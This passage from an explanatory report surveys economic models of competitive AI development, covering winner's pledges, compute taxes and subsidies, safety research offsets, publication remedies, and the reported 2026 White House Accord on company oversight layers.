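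Bova and colleagues find that firms usually would not back out once they know who is ahead. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chose a safety level of 0.2 and had an expected payoff of 0.2. If it dislikes the causes half as much as a disaster, a pledge of 89 percent makes full safety its best choice and raises its expected payoff to 0.56. A leader has nothing to gain only if it is so far ahead that it already takes no risk.

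These results carry over to real companies only if the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, to stop companies from leaving the sacrifice to others, but they concede that a company with such powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts. The model is also favourable to the clause because only the winner's AI is dangerous in it. When every contestant's speed adds risk, a full pledge removes only one of the two causes.

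### Cheaper computing power and cheaper safety

Governments could also change what developers pay for their inputs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance wins the contest, but better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

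(compute for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Performance is proportional to C^β, where C is the compute spent on it. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the initial risk is 10 percent. Doubling compute then lowers the risk to 8.5 percent if θ is 0.5, but raises it to 11.7 percent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. So a tax on AI chips could make the outcome less safe if extra compute helps safety research more than the resulting performance undermines safety. Jensen and colleagues reached their results by solving many numerical cases, not by proof.

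A large enough subsidy to a single developer always makes the outcome safe in this model, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, and its effect depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer more worried about a disaster often backfires, because the less worried rival takes less care in order to keep up. Subsidising the less worried developer can be better, since it relieves the pressure on the one most likely to respond recklessly.

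They also warn that the result about a very large subsidy may not hold if performance is valuable for its own sake, because the favoured developer would then have a reason to go fast even without rivals.

Better safety research can similarly fail to reduce the danger. In a story from GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before.

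The model behind the story, by Robert Trager and four co-authors, gives one explanation. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the app with Trager, compares the effect to drivers who take more risks once they wear seatbelts. Drivers' extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competing companies may cancel all of it, because they can trade the extra safety for performance that helps them beat their rivals. In the running model, the benefit is also fully offset when safety research halves the danger of each unit of speed.

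Companies already pushing performance as far as is practical cannot offset a safety gain by going faster, so they keep it. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies are careless, and that fairly careful companies may respond by taking more risk. In that case, only large improvements are sure to help.

A speed limit would have the same effect as a practical ceiling on performance. If each contestant in the running model had to stay at a speed of 1, safety research that halved the danger of speed would halve the risk, from 0.3 to 0.15 percent. A subsidy for safety research is therefore worth more alongside a speed limit than on its own.

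### One careful laboratory or a rule for all

Gan tests several remedies in the model fitted to frontier AI, where racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In the first, one of the three laboratories limits its capability research and the other two respond freely.

| Limit on research, as a share of compute | Rivals' research share | Risk if one laboratory keeps to the limit | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain from one laboratory |
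|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

By Gan's formulas, a laboratory that keeps to the 0.06 percent limit alone cuts its chance of winning from 33 to about 1 percent and its expected payoff by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. With the careful laboratory almost out of the contest, each rival has a better chance of the prize and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe, so the rivals slow down from 50 percent, though they still race each other.

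The running model gives a similar answer. If the government imposes the tax of 36 on only one of the three contestants, the risk falls from 11 to 8 percent, about 28 percent of the reduction from taxing all three. Taxing two brings the risk down to 1.6 percent, because the third then faces little competition. But the untaxed contestant then wins 96 percent of the time, and a government whose companies face a foreign rival may not accept that, even though everyone is safer.

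Gan's second test raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, which lowers the racing risk only from 75 to 54 percent. The reduction is small partly because five times the compute produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The laboratories also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers, whose business has no value in the model. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4 percent.

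In the third test, every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, so all of them work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. This ends the contest and also removes the hazard externality. When one of three laboratories does more research, the frontier moves only a third as far as if all three had, so that laboratory gets a third of the benefit of an earlier finish and adds a third of the extra danger. Because benefit and danger shrink in the same proportion, it weighs them as a common rule would. The laboratories slow to the same 0.06 percent without anyone limiting their speed.

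This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A laboratory that delays publication gets a head start, and one that keeps research to itself again has a reason to hurry. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, and could help people who want to misuse the technology. Telling regulators how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect, because it shares no findings. Even perfect publication would achieve only what is best for the laboratories jointly, which differs from the social optimum.

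### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Super intelligence is the administration's new official term for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the text commits each company to four layers of oversight:

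- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the process.

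The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable for now, although Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not create a common government auditor or prescribe a testing method.

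CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. None of the reported steps limits how fast a company develops AI.

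Gan therefore concludes that the accord will not slow the race in the model. Each laboratory still gains as much as before from finishing a month earlier and bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it keeps putting half its compute into capability research. A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold either, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

The accord could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would fall to 54 percent, as in the second test. If they somehow made safety research twice as productive, racing laboratories would speed up, but the risk would fall to 44 percent. Gan does not model how well the controls would work, and better controls might prevent accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face even if the laboratories' speed did not change. There is no evidence yet of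 how much the audits will change.

The outside auditors may also help with other remedies. Tan's deposit needs someone to certify that a system is safe, and rivals who want to match each other's pace need to know that nobody is hiding progress. But the accord attaches no money to an auditor's verdict, and Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish the audit results.

Trump's remarks at the signing worked against restraint. He described competition with China as having a winner and a loser, and said "you're probably not going to have a second place". A company that believes this has a stronger incentive to win than one that expects the runner-up to do well.

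Making the four layers compulsory would bind the companies but still let each choose its own speed. If the companies agreed among themselves to limit their speed, they might break competition law. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even their meetings on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. US authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harm to competition, and Gan thinks they could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output. A speed limit imposed by law would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following a regulation.
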